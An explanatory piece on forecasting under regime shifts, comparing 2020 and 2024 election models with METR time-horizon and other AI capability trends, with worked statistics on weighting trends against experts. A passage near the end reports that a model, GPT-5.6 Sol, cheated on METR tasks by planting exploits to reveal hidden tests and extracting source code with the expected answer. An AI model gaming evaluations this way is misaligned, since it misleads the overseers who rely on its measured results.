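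Joe Biden's withdrawal in July 2024 was a broken leg for every model of a race between Biden and Trump. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon wasn't one for the METR trend, because the forecaster could restart the trend from the new figure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration isn't one either, because it is too uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3x to 3x, and the low end would require a much smaller change to the August forecasts. The model should treat the estimate as a measurement with a wide error, so that a later, better estimate can correct it.

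## What counts as a regime shift

Unlike a broken leg, which spoils one forecast, a regime shift also spoils later ones, because forecasters keep relying on a record that no longer applies. The two can look alike at first. In spring 2020 the American economy behaved unlike anything in the election modelers' data, but it soon recovered. The time horizons METR measures began to rise faster around 2024 and were still doing so in late 2026.

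Four kinds of change can make past errors a poor guide:

| What changes | Election case | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| An input leaves its past range | The pandemic economy of 2020 | Growth in AI chip capacity falls from about sixfold to 2.5-fold a year |
| The link between input and outcome | Polarized voters respond less to the economy | Reasoning models, and AI that helps with AI research |
| The measuring instrument | One party's supporters stop answering pollsters | METR replaces tasks that had become too easy |
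| The thing being forecast | Kamala Harris replaces Joe Biden in 2024 | Forecasters redefine a milestone |

All four changes can cause a run of forecasts that miss in one direction, so forecasters can rarely tell from the errors alone which change has happened.

### The economy in 2020

Before the pandemic, the economy seemed to favor Donald Trump. The Yale economist Ray Fair predicts elections mainly from growth and inflation. With data up to November 2018, his equation gave Democrats only 45.7 percent of the two-party vote in 2020, according to the financial news site Zawya. The political scientist Seth Masket noted that real output then fell almost 10 percent between the first and second quarters of 2020.

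Many election equations use economic growth in the second quarter. The Center for Politics describes one from 1990 with two predictors, the polls around Labor Day and second-quarter growth expressed as an annual rate. A 9.5 percent fall in one quarter is a 33 percent fall at an annual rate.

An invented example shows what such a number does to a fitted line. Suppose that in 18 past elections this growth rate averaged 3 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The president's party won 51 percent of the vote in an average year, and each extra point of growth was worth half a point of vote. Growth of −33 percent is 36 points below average, so the predicted share is 51 − 18 = 33 percent. The standard error of the prediction is

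σ × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

where σ is the standard deviation of the unpredictable part of the result, n is the number of elections, x is this year's growth, x̄ is the past average, and S is the sum of the squared distances of past growth from that average. With σ = 3 and S = 17 × 9 = 153, the standard error is 3.1 points in an average year and 9.3 in 2020. Even 9.3 is too small, because the formula assumes that the line stays straight twelve standard deviations from the average.

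Real models produced similar results. Fortune (2020) described one that had Trump losing the popular vote 65 to 35. The Week's *The political lessons of the 1918 pandemic* applied the political scientist Alan Abramowitz's "Time for Change" model, which relies on second-quarter growth and the president's approval rating. With growth of −5 percent, which was better than economists expected, the model implied a Democratic win of about 388 electoral votes to 150. Masket called his own forecast "absurdly low" and probably not plausible. He kept only the conclusion that conditions were terrible for an incumbent.

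The *Economist*'s model depended less on any one statistic. Morris (2020), in *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*, describes an economic index of eight variables, each scaled by how far it was from its average annual growth. The modelers fitted the equation with a method that shrinks coefficients toward zero, and its typical error on elections left out of the fit was 2.6 points. *Fortune* reports that the model showed an even race in March. Biden moved clearly ahead in the forecast on April 1, and by October 2 the model projected 340 electoral votes for him.

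Its designers decided against adding extra error for the pandemic. They would have had to guess how much to add, and Morris said in the Los Angeles Times' *Biden leads in the polls* (2020) that such assumptions are "really hard to make in a way that makes your model better." In *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) argued that 2020 was not fundamentally different from earlier elections in voters' intentions. They left out the possibility of a new outbreak in late October, a candidate's death, or large numbers of uncounted mail ballots.

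The modelers later regretted not including a forecast of the economy in November. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that the model instead used the state of the economy on the day of the forecast. This made the early forecasts too confident in a year when output could collapse and rebound within months.

538, then still run by Nate Silver, was more cautious. According to Ahmed's student comparison, *Taking a Deep Dive into FiveThirtyEight and The Economist's Election Forecasts*, it relied more on polls and less on fundamentals than the *Economist* did. Another student analysis, *Voter Turnout*, describes the extra uncertainty 538 allowed for turnout during the pandemic.

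Extra uncertainty can have odd effects if a modeler adds it in the wrong place. In September, 538's simulations implied that if Trump won California, he would still have a 30 percent chance of losing the election, even though a Republican who carries California has almost certainly won a national landslide. Gelman and colleagues suspected that the errors in different states were too independent, which can happen when a modeler adds separate, fat-tailed errors to each state.

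Biden won 52.3 percent of the two-party vote. The table compares that result with four forecasts, including one from a model described in Political Science Now's *Forecasting the 2020 Presidential Election*.

| Forecast | Biden's share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fair's equation, with 2018 data | 45.7% | −6.6 |
| The economic model in Fortune | 65% | +12.7 |
| Leading economic indicators plus polls | 55% | +2.7 |
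| The *Economist* on September 1 | 54% | +1.7 |

The two forecasts that included polls did much better than the two that relied on the economy. The Economist's final forecast gave Biden a 97 percent chance of winning and a range of 259 to 415 electoral votes, while 538's gave him an 89 percent chance. Biden won with 306 electoral votes, a result compatible with either probability.

The final polls had Biden ahead by about 8 points, and he won by 4.5, a larger error than usual. So the forecasters who worried about the economy were worried about the wrong part of their models, at least once they had polls to combine with the economic data.

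By the definition used here, the economy of 2020 wasn't a regime shift, because it didn't last. But it could still damage later forecasts. If the modeler in the invented example adds 2020 to the data, with growth of −33 percent and Trump's actual share of 47.7 percent, the estimated effect of a point of growth drops from 0.5 to 0.14 points of vote. Ordinary booms and recessions then barely change the forecast.

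The slowdown in AI chip sales has lasted longer. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth halved from 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3. Anyone who had extended the 2023 rate for three years would have overestimated the computing power sold by a factor of about 14.

However, measured capabilities didn't slow down with the chips. The effect may be delayed, because companies need time to install chips and train models on them, or better training methods may have made up for the slowdown. If better methods are the reason, the link between compute and capability has changed as well.

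### The same input with a different effect

Polarized voters mostly stay with their party whatever the economy does, so the *Economist*'s 2020 model multiplied economic growth by the share of swing voters in a long-running academic survey. In a hypothetical example, if a point of growth shifts the vote by 1 point when 30 percent of voters are swing voters, it shifts the vote by only 0.4 points when 12 percent are.

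Gelman and colleagues note that polarization makes vote shares easier to predict but winners harder, because the contests are closer. Suppose a forecaster expects Biden to get 54 percent of the two-party vote, give or take 2 points, and Biden needs 51.7 percent to win the Electoral College. His chance of winning is then about 87 percent. Lowering his expected share by half a point, a difference far too small to measure, cuts that chance to about 82 percent.

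In AI, the clearest change of this kind came with *reasoning models*, which companies train to work through many intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight growth curves on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following months, then added the next release and repeated both steps.

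Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best fit three of the measures: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics scores. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A single line fit the fourth measure, which is based on a coding test called WeirdML. The test gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a situation companies have not trained for. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

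In those months, companies used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and more computing power for each answer. This matters for a compute trend forecast because the same training budget now produced a more capable model. The *Economist*'s modelers had a measure of polarization to put in their equation, but AI forecasters had no measure of "reasoning" before reasoning models appeared.

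### New tasks and missing respondents

Bad news about a candidate can make their supporters less willing to answer pollsters. The polls then swing even if nobody has changed their mind. Heidemanns and colleagues corrected for this by comparing pollsters who adjust their samples for party with pollsters who don't. If those who adjust have Biden ahead by 6 points and those who don't have him ahead by 9, the model treats the 3-point gap as bias, which can vary over the campaign.

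The correction fails if both groups of pollsters miss the same people. If the Republicans who answer surveys are less loyal to Trump than the Republicans who hang up, a sample with the right number of Republicans will still understate his support, and comparing the two groups won't reveal the error. This could explain much of the polling miss in 2020.

METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite shows how a change in measurement can look like faster progress. METR removed some tasks, corrected others and added 73. On the new suite, the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The models had not changed, but lowering the estimates for old models and raising them for new ones makes the trend steeper.

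| METR's tasks | Doublings a year since 2019 | Doublings a year since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| January 2026 suite | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The apparent acceleration, from the left column to the right, is nearly three times as large on the new suite. METR considers the new tasks better, so a real change may not have shown up clearly on the original suite. But METR also says that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different quantity. It did not retest the pre-2023 models, so the long-run figure in the second row still uses their old estimates.

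METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. By spring, the January suite was almost too easy to measure the best models, and the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended work. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with 4.3 months for models since 2023 on the January suite and about 7 months in METR's original study. The drop from 4.3 to 3.6 is weak evidence of a further speedup, because the new figure lies inside the interval around the earlier one and the two come from different tasks.

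Some of the new tasks require judgment, so a computer can't score them as easily as it scores working code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If METR had included such tasks from the start, its trend might look quite different.

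### A different candidate, a different milestone

In 2020, Gelman and colleagues warned that every forecast of Biden against Trump assumed that both men would still be on the ballot in November. They thought readers could ignore this assumption when looking at a forecast's 50 percent interval, but not its 95 percent interval. In 2024, Biden withdrew from the presidential race 107 days before the election.

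The evidence from the economy and the states' past votes still applied to Harris. But the sitting president was no longer running, which lowers the party's share from 52 percent to 50 in the invented equation at the start of this reference. Most of the recent polls were about a race that was no longer going to take place. 538 suspended its forecast and returned in August with Harris as the candidate and a new way of weighting the polls.

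A forecaster can account for a possible replacement in advance. Suppose that in early July Biden had a 30 percent chance of winning if he stayed in the race, another Democrat would have had a 45 percent chance, and the chance of a replacement was 20 percent. The Democrats' overall chance was then 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 33 percent. This is so close to Biden's own 30 percent that readers could hardly have told from it that a replacement was possible. Separate forecasts for each candidate would have been more useful.

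Definitions of AI milestones change with less publicity. The AI Futures Project used to forecast a "superhuman coder," but its 2026 model forecasts the Automated Coder instead. A later date for the second milestone would not mean that the project now expected the first one later. Expert surveys have the same problem when a new round changes a definition, and readers who see only the median year on a chart cannot tell that it changed.

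### Has AI progress sped up?

AI progress on software and mathematics has almost certainly sped up. Epoch AI found the speedup on three measures, and it remained when they prepared the data in four different ways. One of these corrected for the possibility that companies seem to improve faster just because they release models more often.

On the January suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 5.7 months. It then doubled every 3.7 months, reaching 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Fithian's finding that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks suggests that horizons could have grown quickly through that range without models improving much. This can't explain the faster growth after February 2025, because the horizon was already above that range. Errors in the two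 later measurements could explain it, since a combined error of one standard deviation would lengthen the doubling time from 3.7 months to about 5.

Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection in *General capability* that a forecaster can't say progress has sped up without a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, and nobody has one for AI capability. Suppose three successive models score 1, 2 and 3 on an index. Squaring the scores to get 1, 4 and 9 keeps the models in the same order but turns steady progress into acceleration, while taking square roots turns it into a slowdown.

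This is a good reason to distrust claims that AI in general is improving twice as fast, but it matters less for a forecast of the time horizon itself. Hours of human work are a real unit, and anyone predicting next year's time horizon needs to know how quickly it has been growing, however well it measures intelligence.

The data also can't settle what kind of acceleration this is. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the results from the January suite. They describe the past almost equally well but give very different dates for two future time horizons:

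| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (constant doubling time) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never |

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits AI progress into a base component and a reasoning component, models each with an S-shaped curve, and predicts a plateau in the near future unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. In February, when the paper made this prediction, the measured horizon was about 12 hours. By November it was about a work week, so the plateau has not come yet. METR avoids S-curves in its own forecasts because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

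A statistical test for a break does not solve this problem. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgment about experiments with that of human experts, uses such a test. The researchers tried every break date that left at least three models on each side, fitted separate lines before and after each date, and kept the date that improved the fit most. Their compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months (interval 1.7 to 5) since then.

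Two lines always fit any data at least as well as one. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) also proves that if a trend accelerates smoothly, with no break, the standard test will still report a break once there is enough data. The *TasteVal* result is therefore weak evidence that anything special happened in December, though it is strong evidence that the rate changed, since even the slow end of the interval is far below 14 months.

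A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025, but the evidence comes mostly from one company. METR found that Anthropic's scores on an internal index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in speed. Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR could see, make that explanation much less convincing.

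A one-time jump and a faster growth rate can produce similar horizons at first, but the gap between them then widens. Suppose a horizon was doubling twice a year. After six months, it will be two doublings higher if it jumps by one doubling and continues at the old rate, or if it doesn't jump but its rate rises to four doublings a year. Two years after that, the horizon growing at the faster rate will be 16 times as long as the other.

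Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it could plausibly be read in several ways. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence for its view that AI probably caused most of the speedup.

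How long the faster rate lasts depends on its cause. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes two explanations. AI may be doing more of the research, in which case better models will speed it up further. Or progress may have become easier for a while, for example because reinforcement learning was new and had a lot of room to grow. Shortages of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, though they have not prevented a doubling so far.

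*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, took the second view. It predicted that the trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. METR's 3.6-month figure shows no sign of a slowdown so far, but the forecast period runs through 2027.

Nothing here shows a similar acceleration in ordinary work. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps could exist even if the internal and extrapolated horizons grew equally fast, but OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June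 and October. Four months is too short to measure a growth rate well, but a forecaster who wants to predict employment or research output should not assume that METR's doubling time applies.

### How long a shift takes to show

Suppose that the time horizon has been doubling every 7 months and suddenly starts to double every 4. That is a change from 1.7 to 3 doublings a year, or 1.3 more. The forecaster measures the new rate by fitting a line to the releases since the change, and each measurement scatters around the line with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The standard error of the slope is

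0.5 / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

where t is each release date in years and t̄ is the average date. Six releases spread evenly over a year give a sum of 0.7 and a standard error of 0.6 doublings a year. The difference of 1.3 is then only about two standard errors.

The last column of the table shows how high the chance that the shift has happened would rise from 20 percent if the measured rate were exactly 3 doublings a year.

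| Releases | Months since the change | Standard error of the rate | Difference in standard errors | Chance of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 6 | 12 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 72% |
| 9 | 19 | 0.3 | 4.0 | Over 99% |

After five months of data, the forecaster's opinion has barely changed, but a forecast that keeps the old rate falls behind by a factor of 2.4 every year.

A standard deviation of half a doubling is about right for Claude Opus 4.5 on the January suite, but the scatter was larger on METR's original tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the width of the same model's interval there, which ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes and implies a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings. At that level, six releases would separate the two rates by only 1.2 standard errors. Errors that neighboring releases share, such as incorrect human completion times for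 the longest tasks, make detection even slower.

A forecaster who knows where the old trend line stood on the day of the change can force the new line to start from that point, which raises the difference after six releases from 2.2 standard errors to 3.8. But this only works if the change affected the rate alone. Reasoning models brought a jump as well as a faster rate, and a new suite of tasks can move the starting point on its own.

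Larger changes can be detected sooner, which is why *TasteVal* could report a clear change in less than a year. Shortening the doubling time from 14 months to 3 adds 3.1 doublings a year. With six releases and the same scatter, that increase would be more than five standard errors from zero.

Such a change is far harder to detect in elections. In the invented example with 18 elections, suppose polarization cuts the effect of a point of growth from 0.5 to 0.25 points of vote share. If future elections are as noisy as past ones, the change would take about 65 of them, or 260 years, to reach two standard errors. Election modelers have to infer it from other evidence, such as the falling share of swing voters.

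## How weights should change after a shift

Precision weights depend only on the ratio of the two errors, so after a regime shift, weight should move from the trend to the experts only if the shift multiplies the trend's error by more than it multiplies theirs. People often advise relying more on experts when a trend breaks because the old trend line becomes unreliable, while a person can notice that the world has changed and adjust. But expert error can grow too, so the size of both increases matters.

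Suppose that before a shift, the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 doublings for the trend and 1.0 for the experts, and that the two errors are independent.

| Situation | Trend error | Expert error | Weight on trend | Error of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.5 | 1.0 | 80% | 0.45 |
| After, if experts adjust well | 1.0 | 1.2 | 59% | 0.77 |
| After, if experts adjust badly | 1.0 | 2.0 | 80% | 0.89 |

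The shift doubles the trend's error in both cases. If it also doubles the experts' error, the forecast becomes half as accurate, but the best weights stay the same.

The argument can still hold when experts lose as much accuracy as the trend in absolute terms. If both errors grow by 0.5 doublings, to 1.0 for the trend and 1.5 for experts, the trend's weight falls from 80 percent to 69 percent, because its error doubles while the experts' error grows by half.

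### Do experts adjust better?

Experts have an advantage when they learn about a change from a source other than the benchmark data. An engineer who knows that a chip factory has closed can revise a forecast months before any benchmark score reflects it. If the first sign of a shift is a run of surprising scores, experts find out at the same time as someone fitting a trend line to them.

The recent record of expert forecasts is mixed at best. In Todd's review, AI experts underestimated the pace of progress, though by less than superforecasters did. Someone who took company leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

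Expert panels can also be slow to move. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale devised by Nate Silver that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. During those nine months, the longest 80 percent time horizon rose from 25 minutes to about 3 hours. A forecast for 2040 shouldn't jump with every benchmark result, so small revisions may be right, but they are not much evidence that the panel reacts quickly to a shift.

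Experts with a good track record may not stay accurate after a shift either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations when outcomes depended mostly on technology, partly by trusting straight lines on logarithmic charts. Their technical predictions held up much better than their political ones, and Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more from now on. If so, some of the experts' apparent skill came from the accuracy of the trend, and a forecaster who weights them based on their past errors will give them too much weight after a shift.

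When the trend and the experts' sense of the pace come from the same chart, a shift adds the same error to both. If this shared error has variance s², it adds s² to the trend's variance, to the experts' variance and to their covariance c. The earlier formula for correlated errors uses only each variance minus c, so the additions cancel. In the example, a shared error with a variance of 0.75 raises the trend's error from 0.5 to 1.0 and the experts' from 1.0 to 1.3. A forecaster who used those numbers in ordinary precision weighting would cut the trend's weight from 80 percent to 64 percent, but the right weight is still 80 percent. The blend's error does rise, from 0.45 to 0.97.

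### Widening and averaging

The least controversial response to a shift is therefore to widen the forecast's range, whether or not the weights change. A 90 percent interval built on an error of 0.5 doublings contains the outcome only 59 percent of the time if the error has grown to 1.0. But widening the range doesn't correct a forecast centered in the wrong place.

An AI forecaster could copy FiftyPlusOne's rule of widening the range when sources disagree, but the rule would miss some shifts. Two sources that rely on the same outdated chart will agree, so the range won't widen.

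A second response is to move toward equal weights, since nobody knows the new ratio of errors right after a shift. The table shows how much this raises or lowers the forecast error when the trend's error is 1.0, the old weight was 80 percent, and the experts' error ranges from 0.8 to 2.0.

| Expert error | Best weight on trend | Blend error at best weight | At 80% | At 65% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
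| 0.8 | 39% | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 | 59% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.12 |

Moving the weight halfway, to 65 percent, adds at most about 0.08 doublings of error compared with the best weight. Keeping the old weight can add 0.19, and switching to equal weights can add 0.22. A forecaster who can't tell which row applies should probably move part of the way.

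The econometricians David Hendry and Michael Clements made a related case for averaging in their 2004 paper *Pooling of Forecasts*. When a sudden shift in level affects several models that are flawed in different ways, their average can be more accurate than the best of them. Suppose a jump in capability leaves one model 1 doubling too low and another, which usually runs high, 0.6 too high. Their average is only 0.2 too low. If the jump leaves both models 1 doubling too low, their average is also 1 doubling too low. Pooling several extrapolations of METR's chart with a panel that has studied the chart therefore offers little of this protection.

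### How much old data to keep

Often it makes more sense to correct the trend than to reduce its weight. Forecasters can refit it using only data from after the shift, but a short record gives a noisy estimate. M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that including some data from before a break can improve a forecast, because it reduces the estimate's variance even though it adds bias.

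Here is a simple version of the tradeoff. A forecaster estimates the growth rate by averaging yearly growth over the v years since the change and m years before it. If the rate changed by d and each year's growth has random noise with standard deviation K, the mean squared error of the estimate is

(d × m/(m + v))² + K²/(m + v).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. With two years of new data and noise of 0.5 doublings a year, the typical errors, in doublings a year, are as follows.

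| Years of older data included | Rate changed by 0.9 | Rate changed by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Adding one older year helps if d is smaller than K × √((v + 1)/v). With two new years, the cutoff is 0.61 doublings a year.

METR's time horizons fall on both sides of it, depending on the tasks. On the January 2026 suite, the rate since 2023 is 0.9 doublings a year higher than the long-run rate, so the forecaster should drop the older years. On the original suite the difference is about 0.3, and some older data would help. (The long-run rate includes the recent years, so both differences understate the change somewhat.)

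Figures from August 2025 allow a small test of refitting. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. GPT-5 then had a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's original tasks. Extrapolating over the three and a half months until Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 240 minutes at the 2025 rate and 197 at the historical one. METR measured 289 minutes. The 2025 rate, from the shorter record, came closer, but the test is not decisive because the measurement's interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

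A forecaster can avoid choosing a cutoff date by letting the growth rate drift over time, as FiftyPlusOne does with the effects of incumbency and fundraising. FiftyPlusOne's polling averages also discount old data. An older poll loses about 3 percent of its weight per day early in the campaign and 14 percent per day in the final two weeks, so its weight halves in 23 days at first and in less than 5 at the end.

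Suppose the true growth rate in AI drifts by about 0.3 doublings a year from one year to the next, and each year's measured growth has noise of 0.5. A Kalman filter, the standard formula for this kind of model, eventually moves the estimate 45 percent of the way toward each new year's measured growth. If the true rate then suddenly rises from 1.9 to 2.8, the estimate is on average 2.3 after one year, 2.5 after two and 2.6 after three. A forecaster could do better than the filter by recognizing the shift immediately, but would do worse by repeatedly seeing shifts that weren't there.

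### Temporary shocks and doubtful readings

All of these repairs assume that the change is lasting. For the spring of 2020, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri proposed keeping the extreme months in an economic model but treating their shocks as having a much larger variance. Those months then have little effect on the model's estimates of normal economic relationships. Lenza and Primiceri warned that dropping the data makes forecasts far too confident, because it ignores the possibility of such shocks.

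The invented election equation broke down in 2020. Adding that year as an ordinary data point cut the estimated effect of one point of growth from 0.5 to 0.14 points of vote share. If the modeler instead assumes that the noise in 2020 had ten times the usual standard deviation, the estimate stays close to the original, at 0.47.

Discounting the data on AI's recent growth in the same way would be a mistake if the faster pace lasts, because those data are the evidence for it. Discounting makes more sense for individual measurements that are hard to trust. For example, in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating. The model had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one task it had extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected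 more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

Estimates of long horizons are also uncertain because of the tasks used to measure them. METR (2026) notes that none of the roughly 230 tasks in the January suite takes people more than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes a result uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. A reading with twice the usual standard deviation should count a quarter as much in the fit, so that the forecaster can use it without fully trusting it.

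### Asking how long the new rate will last

Experts can also estimate the probability that the new rate will last, which no trend line provides. A forecaster can then mix the fast and slow trends, weighting the fast one by its probability, q. If the fast and slow trends forecast F and S doublings, respectively, their disagreement adds q(1 − q)(F − S)² to the variance, as in 538's August mixture.

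METR's fast rate since 2023 is a doubling every 131 days and its long-run rate is one every 196 days, a difference of 0.92 doublings a year. With q = 0.6, the disagreement term adds 0.2 to the variance of a one-year forecast, which hardly matters, but 5.1 to the variance of a five-year forecast. That is more than the 3.6 from the trend's own error of about 1.9 doublings.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of 24 hours allowed for a possible speedup in roughly this way. At the rates METR published later that month, the slow trend would reach about 18 hours by the end of the year and the fast one 34. A mixture with q = 0.43 would be centered on her 24 hours.

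The survey question needs careful wording. Suppose experts think the fast rate has a 70 percent chance of surviving each year, after which growth returns to the slow rate for good. The chance that it survives five years is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. If the survey asks only whether the fast rate will last until then, the forecaster will use q = 0.17 and get

1.86 × 5 + 0.17 × 0.92 × 5 = 10.1 doublings.

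But a fast period that ends in the fourth year still leaves the horizon far above the slow trend. Under the experts' assumption, the fast rate lasts 2.33 of the five years on average, so the forecast should be

1.86 × 5 + 0.92 × 2.33 = 11.4 doublings.

The survey should therefore ask how many of the next five years will be fast.

This method uses the chart only once, to estimate the two rates, and asks experts about things they may know more about, such as whether companies can keep increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning. The main objection is that nobody has scored such answers for AI, so a panel that has been too cautious about benchmark scores could also be too cautious about q. The two rates also leave out the possibility that progress speeds up again or stalls. A forecaster who takes either seriously should add a third trend with its own probability.

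### LEAP's forecast for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's April 2026 survey for LEAP provides a real question for comparing these methods. It asked respondents to predict the longest 80 percent time horizon that would be reached by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and 255 days remained in the year after April 20.

METR's doubling times are for the 50 percent horizon, so extending them requires an assumption that both horizons grow at the same rate. A formula from METR (2026) shows what this involves. If h is the 50 percent horizon and β measures the steepness of the success curve, then

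80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80 percent horizon is 2/β doublings shorter than the 50 percent horizon. As long as β stays the same, both horizons double at the same rate. If β fell from 1 to 0.8, the gap would widen from 2 doublings to 2.5.

Decent evidence supports the assumption. METR describes the two trends as very similar. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's model, which fits a separate slope to each AI system, with one that uses a single slope for all systems and so implies a constant gap between the trends. The single-slope model did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

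The growth of the 80 percent horizon can also be checked directly. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of forum comments, listed GPT-5's 80 percent horizon as 25 minutes in August 2025, compared with 20 for the previous record. By May 2026 the record was 3 hours and 6 minutes, a doubling every 95 days. Some of that growth comes from METR's change of tasks in January. If the new tasks raised GPT-5's 80 percent horizon by as much as its 50 percent one, the doubling time was about 120 days. Both doubling times are much closer to METR's recent rates than to 196 days.

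From 1.5 hours, a doubling every 196 days leads to

1.5 × 2^(255/196) = 3.7 hours

by December 31. The 131-day rate gives 5.8 hours, and the 89-day rate, which METR estimated from models since 2024, gives 10.9. These figures start the clock on the day of the survey. If the record-holding model had come out two months earlier, the first two would be 4.6 and 7.9.

The experts' median was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of 216 days. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public predicted 3. All three groups expected slower growth than METR's slowest trend, although its recent figures pointed to faster growth. The experts' median is below what either trend predicts, so no value of q between 0 and 1 produces it. Perhaps the experts expected a slowdown, or allowed for METR being slow to publish.

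On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published the reading of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The slow trend projected that level for mid-November, and the 131-day trend projected it for early September. The year-end record can be higher than this reading but not lower, so the reading can't show that a forecast of 5.8 hours was too high.

METR has not published a later 80 percent figure, and there may never be one on the same tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ended with Mythos in May. This was foreseeable, since METR (2026) had written in a February progress report that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less, and in March Cotra called the benchmark nearly saturated.

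News reports in November gave a 50 percent horizon of about a work week. If that means 40 hours, and the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is the same as for GPT-5 (137 minutes to 25 minutes), the best available guess for the 80 percent horizon is about 7.3 hours. The 40-hour figure is subject to uncertainty in human task times, and the same uncertainty here gives a range of about 3 to 17 hours.

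The table shows how several blends, averaged in doublings, score against two possible answers. The first is 3.1 hours, which would be the answer if only the January tasks count, and the second is 7.3 hours.

| Forecast method | Forecast (hours) | Miss in doublings if the answer is 3.1 | Miss in doublings if the answer is 7.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 3.4 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Half experts, half 196-day trend | 3.5 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
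| 196-day trend alone | 3.7 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Half experts, half 131-day trend | 4.4 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Mixture of the two trends, q = 0.6 | 4.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 20% experts, 80% 131-day trend | 5.2 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| 131-day trend alone | 5.8 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| 89-day trend alone | 10.9 | +1.8 | +0.6 |

If the answer is 3.1 hours, the experts' forecasts look excellent, but only because METR stopped measuring. As forecasts of what AI can do, the first three rows were too low by about a factor of 2. Moving weight from the 131-day trend to the experts because of the shift would have made the forecast worse.

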